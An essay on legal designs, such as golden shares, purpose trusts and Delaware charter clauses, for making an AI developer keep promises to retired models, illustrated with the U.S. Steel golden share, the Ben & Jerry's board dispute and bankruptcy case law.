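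Suppose a developer promises never to delete a retired model's weights and to pay $1 million a year into a fund for the model's benefit. The company's constitution forbids it to break either promise without a guardian's written consent. New managers later want to save money, and the guardian refuses to consent to either change. The weights survive because nobody at the company may delete them. But the refusal doesn't make the managers send the annual payment. If they withhold it, the guardian can prove only that they needed its consent to do so.

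The usual penalty for ignoring a veto has the same limit. A constitution can void anything done without consent, so that a court treats a forbidden sale as if it had never happened. But this does not help when the company fails to make a payment, hire a safety team, or check whether stored files are still readable.

A veto over deletion can stop a developer from choosing to delete weights, but it does little to prevent their loss through neglect. Someone has to pay for storage, replace failing disks and move the files when systems change. If a developer rents its storage and stops paying, the storage company may eventually delete the weights, even though nobody at the developer decided to.

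A drafter could try to avoid the problem by describing an omission as an act, so that the company needs consent to "stop" or "delay" something. The US government did this at U.S. Steel in 2025.

### The government's share in U.S. Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy Pittsburgh-based U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds, but President Trump allowed it in June 2025 after the companies accepted a national security agreement. According to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, Nippon promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel. The government received its first golden share, which has no economic value but lets it appoint one director and veto certain decisions.

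Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the list of reserved matters from the company's charter. Some of the vetoes expire:

| U.S. Steel needs consent to | Until |
|---|---|
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois | 18 June 2027 |
| Reduce employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
| Close, idle or sell any other production site | 18 June 2035 |
| Reduce, waive or delay the promised investments | No date given |
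| Move its headquarters from Pittsburgh | No date given |

The company also needs consent to "fail to follow" the government's recommendations on trade actions. A failure and a delay are both omissions, and the charter requires consent for them just as it does for a sale.

Consent must come from Trump or someone he names while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) stated that he held the share himself. He named William Kimmitt, a trade official, to use the vetoes and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board.

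### Granite City

The government first used its position in September 2025. U.S. Steel had idled one of Granite City's blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023, according to *U.S. Steel Changes Course, Will Keep Processing Raw Steel at Granite City*, so the plant no longer made raw steel. It still processed slabs made elsewhere. U.S. Steel told the plant's 800 workers that the processing would stop in November, though it would keep paying them. AP's *US Steel changes course and will keep processing raw steel* (2025) reported that the company planned no layoffs or pay cuts before the plant's protection ran out in 2027.

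According to Fortune (2025), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then telephoned the chief executive, David Burritt, to say that he would not allow the plant to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. In a television interview, Lutnick called the idea of paying people at an idle plant "nonsense". Within days U.S. Steel announced that it would keep supplying the slabs.

The Harvard Law Review article treats the blocking of the plan as an exercise of the veto, but the White House, quoted by Transport Topics (2025), said it had blocked the plan with the "threat" of using the share. Nobody therefore had to decide whether the plan broke the charter, which makes an exception for "Temporary Idling".

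A veto on stopping an activity can thus act like a duty to continue it. To comply, U.S. Steel had to ship slabs, run machinery and supervise shifts week after week, while the government only had to refuse. But it helped that the plant was already running and that the company had announced its plan two months ahead. The government also had other ways to put pressure on U.S. Steel. Trump's order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, prohibits the purchase unless the companies sign the security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". Steelmakers also depend on the government for tariffs. A private trust has no such powers, so the same telephone call from one might not have changed the company's plan.

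The veto could only keep the plant doing what it already did. The list of reserved matters did not require U.S. Steel to relight a furnace or maintain a minimum output, so the company might have complied by processing a few slabs a week. The company can close the plant from June 2027.

U.S. Steel did restart one of the two furnaces. It announced the restart in December 2025, describing it as ordinary business planning in response to customer demand (U. S. Steel, 2025). The company reported that by 30 March 2026 the furnace was producing steel and it had hired about 400 people (U. S. Steel, 2026). A company has reason to play down political pressure, but demand is a plausible explanation because the government had no veto that could have required the restart.

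The same limits would apply to a guardian with a veto over withdrawing an old AI model. The developer would have to keep the model running, but it could let the service become slow and expensive until almost nobody used it. The veto also would not bring back models that the developer had already withdrawn.

### A veto on delaying an investment

Granite City's workers could point to an activity that was about to stop, but much of the $11 billion was for things that did not yet exist. Suppose U.S. Steel had scheduled $500 million of spending on a new mill this year and spent nothing. Its charter would make this delay void because the government had not consented, but declaring the delay void would not build the mill. The government would have to ask a court to order the spending, or use whatever remedies the unpublished security agreement contains. The Harvard Law Review article describes the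 government's rights as enforceable, though it also cites Sarah Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council, who thinks the enforcement options are "relatively weak".

This has not been tested, because the investment is going ahead. *U.S. Steel pledges up to $2.5 billion in upgrades to Mon Valley* (Dufalla, 2026) described planned upgrades to the company's plants near Pittsburgh as part of its commitment to invest $11 billion by 2028. In October 2026 the board approved full funding for a new mill there, costing nearly $3 billion. Construction still depended on permits, and *U.S. Steel Approves Full Funding for Nearly $3 Billion Pennsylvania Mill* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave late 2029 as the expected start of production.

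The veto probably deserves little credit for this. The new mill will replace one that is 87 years old and let the company make automotive steel that it cannot produce competitively there now. Nippon also raised its investment promises to get the purchase approved, before the golden share existed. The veto may matter more if steel prices collapse halfway through construction.

The share doesn't cover moving work to non-union plants within the United States, which was one of the United Steelworkers union's main fears about the new owner. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) quotes the law professor Alvin Velazquez, who thought the share could help the union in its contract talks but called it "a wild card" in the hands of a president without a firm commitment to unions. Other labour experts thought the company might resist higher wages because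 the government's vetoes made it harder to change its plans in a downturn.

The union then negotiated its own investment promise in a tentative contract, reached in November 2026, that covers more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites. The contract includes $4.5 billion of capital investment at plants where the union represents the workers, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). If its members ratify the contract, the union will be a party to that promise and can complain of a breach without asking Kimmitt to act. It can also threaten to strike when the contract comes up for renewal.

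### Ben & Jerry's: a board with a contract

Ben & Jerry's relied on a contract instead of a special share. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board within Ben & Jerry's to protect its social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever ran the finances and operations, and the board could sue if Unilever broke the agreement.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop doing business in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The following June, Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to Avi Zinger, who would continue selling there. Ben & Jerry's board sued on 5 July 2022 to stop the sale, as Fortune (2022) reported, but Unilever replied that the sale was already complete. In August a federal judge, Andrew Carter, refused to suspend the sale while the case continued. To get such an injunction, a claimant has to show harm that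 money could not repair later, and Carter found the predicted harm to the brand too speculative.

A guardian trying to stop the deletion of a model's only copy should find it easier to show irreparable harm than one seeking an overdue payment. Nobody can restore the model afterwards, whereas a court can award the money later, with interest.

Ben & Jerry's and Unilever settled in December 2022. Zinger kept the business, and the terms stayed confidential until Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it. According to the new complaint, Unilever had promised in the settlement to respect the board's responsibility for the social mission and to give $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board, but then objected to some of the groups. The first lawsuit had therefore given the board more promises that it had to go to court to enforce.

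Unilever spun off its ice-cream division as Magnum in December 2025 and kept 19.9% of it, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). New rules limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years, counting years already served, so three had to leave, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Look's *Ben & Jerry's Board Members Say Magnum Blocked Appointment of New Director* reported that the other independent directors complained that Magnum had blocked a new appointment. By 23 January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) described the remaining two as linked to Magnum and Unilever.

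Magnum argues that the directors had become ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026). It has also argued that renewing the board would help the social mission last. Mittal called this "inverted logic", because the founders had created the board to make the mission last (quoted in FoodNavigator's *Unilever faces defamation suit from former Ben & Jerry’s chair*, 2026). She has sued Unilever separately, alleging that it threatened to accuse her publicly of financial misconduct unless she resigned.

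A nine-year limit is not unreasonable in itself, and the British government accepted one for the national directors of The Times in 2019. But at Ben & Jerry's the limit came from the owner's side during a lawsuit, and it removed people who were suing.

A veto would have been the right protection against the change to the board's rules, because the change was an act that could be blocked. If an outside trust had held a class right covering those rules, Magnum would have needed the trust's consent to introduce the limit. The directors had only a claim that the change broke the merger agreement, and they lost their seats long before a court could decide it. The board was also part of the company it was supposed to restrain, which made it easier for the owner to interfere with it.

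The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, had a funding problem similar to the unpaid $1 million a year. McQuiston (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, reported that the parent had stopped providing approved funding under the original acquisition agreement. Magnum had said an audit found weak financial controls at the foundation. The foundation asked to join the board's lawsuit in December 2025 and got permission in March 2026. In August 2026, Ben Cohen, a company co-founder, was still accusing Magnum of starving the foundation of money, according to Fortune (2026).

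On 21 August Kevin Castel, the judge now handling the case, dismissed seven of the former directors' ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He also held that Magnum should replace Unilever as the main defendant (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit*). The case had by then run for 21 months, and no court had decided whether Magnum was entitled to replace the directors.

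### What can make a company act

A guardian who wants a company to do something needs more than a veto, even though the Ben & Jerry's litigation is discouraging. The simplest addition is a contract in which the company promises the guardian, by name, to do it. If the company promises to pay the guardian a fixed sum on a fixed date, a missed payment is an ordinary debt, and the guardian can sue for it without proving irreparable harm or persuading a judge to supervise the company.

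British and American law differ on how far a company can bind itself this way. In Britain, the rule in Russell v Northern Bank does not prevent an ordinary promise to pay, because such a promise does not restrict the company's statutory powers. In Delaware, the doubts concerned contracts that restrict the board. Shobe and Shobe discuss a contract that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company control over many decisions that normally belong to the directors alone. A Delaware court struck down much of that contract in February 2024. The legislature changed the law a few months later, and the state's supreme court has since reversed the ruling (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

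The amended Delaware statute lets a company contract with its current or prospective shareholders to take specified actions, as well as to refrain from them. A guardian who owns even one share, including one that carries only a veto, can therefore make such a contract with the company.

#### Orders to perform

When a company breaks a contract, courts usually award damages for what the other side lost. A guardian loses nothing if the company fails to pay someone else, so its damages might be close to zero. The House of Lords dealt with this problem in Beswick v Beswick (1967). A coal merchant had given his business to his nephew, who promised to pay him a weekly sum for life and then £5 a week to his widow. After the merchant died, the nephew made one payment and stopped. The widow sued on behalf of her husband's estate, which had lost nothing. The judges thought token damages would be unjust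 and ordered the nephew to keep paying.

A guardian could use the same reasoning to enforce a yearly payment to a fund for a model. But judges are much less willing to order someone to run a business. In Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores (1997), a supermarket chain closed a shop in Sheffield that was losing money, although its lease required it to keep the shop open. The House of Lords refused to order the chain to reopen the shop. Lord Hoffmann distinguished an order to achieve a result, which a court can check once, from an order to carry on an activity, which could bring the parties back to court repeatedly.

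An order to interview a retiring model and store the transcript would fall mostly on the achievable side of that line, but an order to give "appropriate weight" to the model's interests would not. With a telephone call, Lutnick secured the kind of continued operation that the landlord in Sheffield could not get from Britain's highest court, which shows how much the government's wider power over U.S. Steel mattered.

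#### Money paid early

A guardian avoids most of these difficulties if the company pays before anyone has a reason to break the promise. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, a fund needs about $17.3 million now to pay out $1 million a year for 30 years, or $25 million to pay it forever. An independent trustee would hold the money, so new managers could not save anything by breaking the promise. Redwood Research's proposal to put an AI's payment in escrow relies on the same idea.

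The company could instead put in $5 million and add $1 million each year. If the company stopped contributing, the fund could keep paying for five years while the guardian sued. A reserve like this would have put the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in a stronger position. But the company would give up money it could have used elsewhere, for a model that may turn out to have no interests.

#### New directors, and vetoes used as leverage

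A guardian who can replace most of the directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can, does not need a court to supervise the managers. The single government director at U.S. Steel can hear about plans early and argue against them, but cannot outvote the other directors.

A veto can also compel performance indirectly if it covers something the company wants. Suppose the developer may not pay a dividend until the guardian has confirmed that this year's $1 million reached the fund. Withholding the $1 million is still an omission, but it now blocks a dividend that shareholders care about. Similarly, Trump's order on U.S. Steel makes permission to own the company depend on continued compliance. A dividend veto works less well against a company that pays no dividends, so a guardian might prefer to make new share issues or large loans conditional on the payment. Any such veto also has to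 be proportionate, or the guardian will be afraid to use it.

The guardian could instead take over the task. In 2025 the shipbuilder Austal gave the Australian government information and veto rights over the company's defence subsidiary. ECGI reports that the government also received an option to buy the subsidiary if control of Austal changed hands. A guardian with a similar option over a copy of a model's weights could store the copy itself rather than force an unwilling developer to do so. The option would have to take effect before the developer lost or deleted the files.

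### When the company is insolvent

An order to pay is worth little if the company has no money. Making bankruptcy a reserved matter may not protect the guardian, because American courts have often refused to let a shareholder block a filing.

The best-known refusal is *Intervention Energy* (2016). An energy company was in difficulty with its lender, which agreed to hold off in return for one ownership unit and a rule that every owner had to approve a bankruptcy filing. When the company filed anyway, the lender asked a Delaware bankruptcy court to dismiss the case. The court refused. In a ruling quoted by Mondaq, it held that the power to block a filing was "void as contrary to federal public policy" where its holder was mainly a creditor and owed no duty to anyone but itself. In *Lake Michigan Beach* that year, an Illinois court rejected a "blocking director" who could refuse a filing without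 owing the company the usual duties, according to Weil.

Courts have disagreed about whether genuine investors can block a company's bankruptcy filing. In *Franchise Services* (2018), a federal appeals court let a preferred shareholder in a car rental company do so. According to JD Supra, the court treated the shareholder as "bona fide", rather than as a lender that had taken a token stake to prevent bankruptcy. But in *Pace Industries* (2020), Delaware bankruptcy judge Mary Walrath refused to enforce a preferred shareholder's blocking right, even though it was in the company's charter. She acknowledged that no earlier case was directly on point (Jones Day, 2020). According to Proskauer, she suggested that a minority shareholder with such a right might owe duties to others.

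Under these rulings, a guardian of promises to AI would have one point in its favour, which is that it isn't a lender trying to recover a loan. But it has invested almost nothing, and it holds the share for a purpose that has little to do with the company's creditors, both of which would count against it. If the company also owes the guardian $1 million a year, the guardian becomes a creditor with a token share and a veto, which is close to the arrangement in *Intervention Energy*. It would be safer for one body to hold the share and another to receive the money.

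When an American company files for bankruptcy, the law stops most lawsuits and collection efforts against it. The promise of yearly payments would become an unsecured claim. If a court valued that claim at $17 million and unsecured creditors received 10 cents on the dollar, the model's fund would get $1.7 million. The company could also ask to abandon a continuing contract with the guardian, such as one to store weights, and the guardian would then have another claim for money.

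Replacing the directors would not help much either. The guardian might still be able to appoint new ones, but they would have to consider the creditors' interests and could not spend the remaining cash on an old promise just because the guardian wanted it.

Bankruptcy would also put a veto over deletion in doubt. A bankrupt company can often sell assets free of other people's claims if the court approves, and the seller's constitution would not bind the buyer of its models. Weights that nobody wanted to buy could be lost if the storage bill went unpaid.

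Money already placed in a properly separate trust has the best chance of surviving a bankruptcy. Creditors may still be able to recover a payment if the company was insolvent when it paid and did not receive reasonably equivalent value in return. Federal bankruptcy law generally covers such transfers made within two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws often reach further back. A court may therefore take back the money if a developer waits until it is in financial trouble to fund its promises. Likewise, an arrangement for an outside custodian to hold a copy of the weights, with storage prepaid for years, would be safest if the developer made it while plainly solvent.

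## Drafting a guardian share for promises to AI

No AI developer appears to have issued a guardian share to protect promises to its models, and no scholar seems to have published a detailed design for one. Three existing proposals each provide part of such a design.

Redwood Research proposes a foundation to hold money earmarked for AI systems. The foundation might also have to make sure that an AI's weights and important conversations are preserved, so that someone could later judge whether the AI kept its side of a deal. The foundation would have no veto over the developer.

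In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, the developer would sign a separate contract with each of several people the AI trusts, promising to pay them if the AI behaved well. These people would promise the AI to spend the money as it asked. They could sue the developer if it didn't pay, but nobody could force them to keep their promise to the AI.

The idea for the veto comes from social enterprise. *Private Ordering in Social Enterprise* describes a single share whose holder can block a company's sale or liquidation, its conversion from a public benefit corporation into an ordinary corporation, and changes to its stated purpose.

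### An illustrative charter

The design below is an illustration for a hypothetical Delaware company that has retired five AI models. The company has promised to keep their weights for 50 years and to hold a fund for them. A real design would need Delaware lawyers.

The company issues one "Class G" share to an independent trust for $1. The share pays no dividend, elects no directors, and expires after 50 years. A university archive keeps a backup copy of the weights, and a bank acting as trustee holds the fund. Under the charter, the company needs the trust's written consent to:

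1. change or remove the promise, this list or any right of the Class G share, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise
2. delete, alter, sell, pledge or give away a protected copy of the weights, or the software, keys and records that go with it
3. take money back from the fund, or pay dividends, buy back shares or pay executive bonuses while the fund is below its floor
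4. merge, sell most of its AI business, move to another state or country, or dissolve, unless a successor has first taken on the promise, issued an equivalent share and received the protected copies
5. issue another Class G share, or create any share or right that could outvote, convert, redeem or cancel the existing one
6. let a subsidiary do any of these things, or move a protected copy into a subsidiary that has not adopted the same rules.

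Each model has two protected copies, one with the company and one with the archive. The company can freely make and delete other copies, so the veto does not interfere with ordinary work such as running a model on rented computers. The clause on weights also covers the software that reads them, because the weights may be useless in 2076 if nobody has kept that software.

The fund spends $1 million a year on storage, the trust's expenses and any other benefits the company has promised the models. If it earns 4% a year after inflation, the amount it needs to last another *n* years is:

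$1 million × (1 − 1.04⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.04

That sets the fund's floor at $21.5 million at the start and $8.1 million with ten years left. The company pays in $25 million, which leaves $3.5 million above the initial floor to cover lawsuits and market losses. If the fund fell to $19 million in its first year, the company would have to add about $2.5 million or stop paying dividends and bonuses. A veto alone cannot compel the company to pay, so a separate contract with the trust would make the top-up a debt.

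### The Delaware rules behind the veto

Under Delaware law, a company's board has the power to manage its business unless the charter provides otherwise, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains. The six restrictions therefore belong in the charter. The Moelis founder's approval rights were in a contract instead, and were so broad that the trial court said they "rendered the Board an advisory body", according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*.

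The founder eventually won, but partly because the shareholder who sued had waited nine years. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the charter could lawfully have contained the same rights, so the contract was only voidable and delay could defeat a challenge to it. A guardian's rights should not depend on challengers waiting too long to sue.

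Section 151 of the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* requires a share's special rights to be stated in the charter or in a board resolution authorised by the charter. It also lets those rights depend on outside events, including a decision by "any person or body", if the charter clearly explains how the events affect the rights. The charter can therefore stop dividends automatically when an independent auditor certifies that the fund is below its floor.

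Section 242 of the Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, protects the share's rights against amendment. If an amendment would adversely change the special rights of a class of shares, a majority of that class must approve it. The trust owns the only Class G share, so such an amendment fails without the trust's vote. The section also protects voting requirements: if a charter requires a larger vote than the law does, only the same larger vote can remove that requirement.

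The first of several gaps in this protection is that it covers only the special rights of a class. In the 2024 case *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, holders of non-voting shares wanted a separate vote on charter amendments that took away shareholders' power to sue officers for damages over carelessness. The Delaware Supreme Court refused because every shareholder had that power, so it was not a special right of their class. As under British law, the charter therefore has to make keeping the weights a right of the Class G share, rather than only state the promise.

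The share must also be its own class. Companies often divide preferred stock into several series, and if an amendment harms the whole class, all the series vote together. A trust with one share in such a class could easily lose the vote.

The charter must also protect the number of Class G shares. Section 242 normally gives a class a vote on increasing its own size, but a charter can give that decision to the shareholders as a whole. If this charter did so, the company could create 99 more Class G shares and issue them to a friendly investor, who would outvote the trust 99 to 1. Many charters also let the board create new series of preferred stock by resolution, so the clause on overriding shares has to limit that authority.

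#### Mergers and moves to another state

A merger can abolish the rights of a class of shares without formally amending the charter. In April 1998 a company called Avatex created an empty subsidiary, Xetava, and the next day announced that it would merge into Xetava, which would then take the name Avatex. The only important difference after the merger would be that the preferred shareholders would own ordinary shares in a company whose charter did not protect them.

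Holders of one series of Avatex preferred stock won in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998) because their veto over changes to the charter applied "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Another series, whose terms lacked those words, had no class vote on the merger. The court said future drafters could also give a class a vote on every merger. The illustrative charter uses the Avatex wording for changes to the promise, and also requires consent for any merger whose successor has not taken on the promise.

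A charter needs separate wording to give the guardian a veto over moving the company to another state. The advertising technology company The Trade Desk had a charter that required two-thirds of the votes to change certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed converting it into a Nevada company with a different charter. By statute the conversion needed only a majority, and the chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the two-thirds rule did not apply because it covered amendments but did not mention conversions. Delaware law extends charter restrictions on mergers to conversions, but only for companies formed before August 2022. A newer company's charter has to name conversions expressly.

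A parent that owns 90% of each voting class of a subsidiary can absorb it through a "short-form" merger, without a shareholders' vote. In a case described in Potter Anderson's *Matulich v. Aegis Communications Group, Inc*, preferred shareholders had a contractual right to consent to mergers but no right to vote on them, so the parent did not need to own 90% of their class. The Class G share should have both rights. A buyer that acquired every other share would then still not qualify for a short-form merger, because the trust would own all of one voting class.

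#### Subsidiaries, lenders and dissolution

Ordinary Delaware law would do little to stop the company from giving away old weights. Section 271, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, gives shareholders a vote only on a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets, and five retired models would rarely amount to that. Even a transfer of everything to a wholly owned subsidiary needs no vote unless the charter requires one.

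Lenders are a greater danger. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc.*, a charter gave one class a vote on any disposal of substantially all the assets, and the court applied this even to a transfer to secured creditors. The legislature then narrowed the rule for charter provisions that take effect from August 2023. Under these provisions, a consent right covers a lender's foreclosure only if the charter expressly includes foreclosure, and even then the law preserves the lender's rights. It is safer to bar the company from pledging the protected copies at all.

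A majority of the voting shares can normally approve a board's proposal to dissolve a company. The company then continues for three years, or longer if a court allows, but only to settle its affairs. This period is much shorter than a 50-year promise, so the charter requires the company to transfer the weights and the promise to a successor before filing for dissolution.

### Who should hold the share

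A government has legal powers that a private guardian lacks, but elections change its aims, and it may waive the promise in return for jobs. A charity concerned with AI welfare would care more about the promise, though it might depend on donations from the developer's staff or investors. A library would probably last 50 years but might be reluctant to sue.

The illustration uses a purpose trust, the legal form Anthropic chose, and gives it only one task. Ideally the same trust would hold Class G shares in several developers. The developers could split the cost of its staff, and the trust would have the same reason to be strict that the Purpose Foundation has.

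The trust has five trustees, who serve staggered six-year terms and cannot be reappointed. They choose new trustees from candidates nominated by two outside bodies, such as a university and a national academy of sciences. Anyone who has worked for the company or owned its shares in the previous five years is ineligible. If a seat stays empty for 90 days, the archive fills it. The company can object publicly to a candidate but has no vote.

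The bank pays the trust's expenses directly from the fund, so managers cannot punish the trustees by cutting their budget. About $300,000 of the annual $1 million would pay for one or two employees and some outside advice, and the reserve for lawsuits is separate. The office is small, but it only has to monitor five sets of files and a short list of company decisions.

#### Inspection

Every quarter the company and the archive calculate a hash of each protected copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit of the file changes. The trust compares each hash with the one the company published when it made the copy. A matching hash proves the file is intact but not that anyone can still run it. So once a year an engineer chosen by the trust loads each model, asks it a few hundred standard questions, and compares its answers with those it gave before retirement.

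The company must tell the trust about any proposed decision on the list at least 60 days in advance, and before the board votes. The trust can read the relevant contracts and question staff in private. Trustees and employees sign confidentiality agreements, but these allow them to report a breach of the promise to a court or the public.

The archive's copy is encrypted. The company, the trust and the bank each hold part of the key, and any two parts unlock it. The bank releases its part only if the company agrees, a court orders it, or the company no longer exists. So no single body can run or leak the model, and the model can still be recovered if one part of the key is lost.

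#### Who can sue the trust

A model cannot complain to a court that the trust has neglected it, so the trust agreement has to name others who can. In the illustration these are the archive, the bank and three individuals. The *Proposal* suggests letting AIs name people they trust. The trust agreement could adapt this by letting each model choose one person from a list of volunteers during its retirement interview. That person would have the right to enforce the agreement on the model's behalf.

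These enforcers could ask a court to order the trustees to act, cancel an improper waiver or remove a trustee. They could not claim damages unless a trustee had been dishonest, because few people would accept the job if they could lose their house over an honest mistake. The company could sue only to stop the trust from exceeding its powers. Redwood Research also wants legal recourse against trustees who betray an AI's interests, and says the United States might not be the best place for such a foundation.

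### How the trust could waive its rights

The trust needs some power to say yes, because nobody can foresee 50 years of changes in technology and business. The danger is that trustees will say yes quickly, privately and for good. The trust agreement therefore sets out a procedure:

1. The company publishes its request and reasons, and the trust accepts comments for 60 days.
2. Four of the five trustees must agree that the change would protect the promise at least as well, or that a serious danger makes it necessary. They publish their reasons.
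3. The archive must separately consent, after hearing from the enforcers.
4. The waiver takes effect 30 days later, which leaves time for an enforcer to go to court.

A waiver covers one named act and lapses after a year if the company has not carried it out. The trust cannot grant a permanent exemption, surrender the share, or accept anything of value for itself. It can demand better protection for the weights in return for consent, but not a new office for the library or a donation to a good cause.

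The archive has a small financial reason to refuse, since the fund pays it to store the weights. That bias is tolerable because it favours keeping the promise. Large research grants from the developer to the archive's parent university would be more worrying, so the trust agreement caps them at a modest amount.

The table compares parts of the design with earlier failures.

| Part of the design | Earlier failure | What would probably have happened |
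|---|---|---|
| Changes to the promise by any method | DnaNudge's majority converted preferred shares despite their class protection | The holder could have pointed to an express ban instead of relying on judges to reconcile two articles |
| Deleting or transferring weights | The publisher of The Times moved its titles to a parent company | The transfer would have been just as invalid, but the guardians would have had 60 days' notice |
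| Fund floor | The Ben & Jerry's Foundation lost its parent's funding | The foundation could have lived on its own capital while it sued |
| Successor must take on the promise | BP's assurances about Britoil ran only to 1990 | BP would have been bound for the full term, and so would any later owner |
| Shares that override the guardian | New votes swamped Greenhalgh's | He could have blocked the share split |
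| Subsidiaries | Reuters' trustees had no votes in Refinitiv after its sale | Refinitiv would have had its own guardian share, if the trustees had insisted |
| 90-day limit on vacancies | An Anthropic board seat chosen by its trust stood empty for months | A similar deadline for directors would have restored the trust's majority sooner |
| Notice before a decision | The Wall Street Journal's committee learned of its editor's resignation too late | The committee could have questioned the editor before he signed |
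| Reasons, delay and second consent | Ridley waived Jaguar's protection in a day | Ford would have had to wait at least three months and persuade a second body |
| No permanent exemptions | Reuters' trustees exempted the Thomson family irrevocably | The merger could not have gone ahead on those terms |

The last two rows show the downside of strict rules. Jaguar was losing money, and Reuters wanted to merge to compete with Bloomberg. Similar delays might prevent the rescue of an AI developer. In the illustration, though, a buyer who accepts the promise does not need a waiver.

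### Dangerous models and court orders

A veto over deletion could be harmful if a retired model turned out to be dangerous. Someone might steal its weights, for example, and use the model to attack computer networks. The company must be able to respond faster than a 60-day consultation allows.

Most emergencies do not require destroying every copy. The company does not have to ask the trust before switching a model off, blocking all use of it or moving its weights offline. If someone is breaking into a data centre, the company can immediately delete the protected copy there and replace it within 90 days, as long as the archive's copy is intact.

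The charter provides a faster procedure for the rare case in which no copy of the weights should exist. A security expert, chosen from a list agreed in advance and paid by the fund, must first find that the weights pose a serious danger that safer storage cannot remove. The trust and the archive then have seven days to decide whether to allow deletion. If they refuse, the company can take the matter to an arbitrator, who must decide within another seven days. The expert and the arbitrator prevent managers from passing off deletion to save money as a safety measure.

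A longer-term problem is that each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model. Protecting a powerful model from a hostile government for 50 years could cost far more than the fund's storage budget. If so, the company should keep both copies in its own most secure facilities and give the archive the right to inspect one. This would make it easier for the company to break its promise, but it would better protect the public from the theft of a powerful model.

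Court orders need a separate exception because a charter cannot override the law. A judge might order a company to destroy a model trained on data it had no right to use. The company would have to obey, but the charter requires it to tell the trust first, where the law allows, and to ask the court to consider sealing the weights rather than destroying them. The exception does not cover orders that the company requested or agreed to in a settlement. Otherwise the company could escape the promise by settling a lawsuit on terms that required deletion.

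Anthropic's promise has a similar exception for extreme cases. The illustration adds someone with a reason to question whether a case is extreme.

### Guardians may not know what a model wants

The trustees could preserve a model's weights for 50 years when the model never cared whether they were kept. It might have preferred to stay in use, or to have the money go to animal welfare. Redwood Research expects many misaligned AIs to be unsure what they would value after more reflection, so asking once may not establish what a model wants.

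This is a serious objection to a guardian with a general duty to promote a model's interests. It is weaker here because the trust enforces a specific promise and does not have to decide whether the model is conscious. Keeping the weights also lets people ask the model again when they have better methods for interpreting its answers.

A model's request for deletion is a difficult case because the trust has to check it independently of the company. The trust could interview the model 100 times with varied wording, sometimes after presenting arguments for each option. If 60 answers favoured deletion and 40 opposed it, the trust would keep the weights. If 98 favoured it, the trust would wait a year and repeat the interviews before using the ordinary waiver procedure. These thresholds are arbitrary, but the model loses little from a delay while nobody is running it.

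The trust would spend the money according to the preferences the model recorded at retirement, within a list of lawful and harmless uses. It would first reserve enough for storage, so that the model could not accidentally spend the money needed to preserve it.

### What investors would pay

Unusual governance may make investors pay less for shares. *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups* (2026) argues that such governance may deter both the capital and the talent that responsible AI development needs, while adding little to what ordinary companies can already do for the public. The article also urges policymakers to examine who holds power in a company instead of relying on its formal structure. By that standard, even a well-drafted Class G share would be of little use if the trustees holding it were inattentive.

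After the board of Ben & Jerry's took its stand on the West Bank in 2021, the market value of its parent company, Unilever, fell by almost $10 billion within a short period, according to Fried and Reiter. More than 30 American states had anti-boycott laws, and several sold their investments in Unilever. The board may not have caused the whole fall, but investors could reasonably fear a guardian who can damage a much larger parent company. Fried and Reiter doubt that most firms would voluntarily accept such guardians unless shareholders could remove them.

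The Class G share carries much less of this risk. The trust cannot speak for the company, choose its customers or decide what it releases. The $25 million fund is 0.05% of the value of a developer worth $50 billion.

Investors' larger concern would be the effect on a takeover. If a buyer offered shareholders $5 billion more than the company's market value, a trust with an unlimited veto could hold up the deal and demand almost anything. Under the illustrative charter, the trust can insist only that the buyer sign the promise, issue a new share, take over the protected copies and fill any gap in the fund. If the two sides disagree about whether the buyer has done so, an arbitrator decides within 21 days. Investors can estimate the cost of those steps before they buy shares, which they could not do if the guardian's purpose were to benefit humanity.

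The share would be easiest to create before the developer needs much outside money. Adding one later means asking existing investors to give something up, though it might still be worth doing if the company wants models to believe its offers.

### What an AI would need to see

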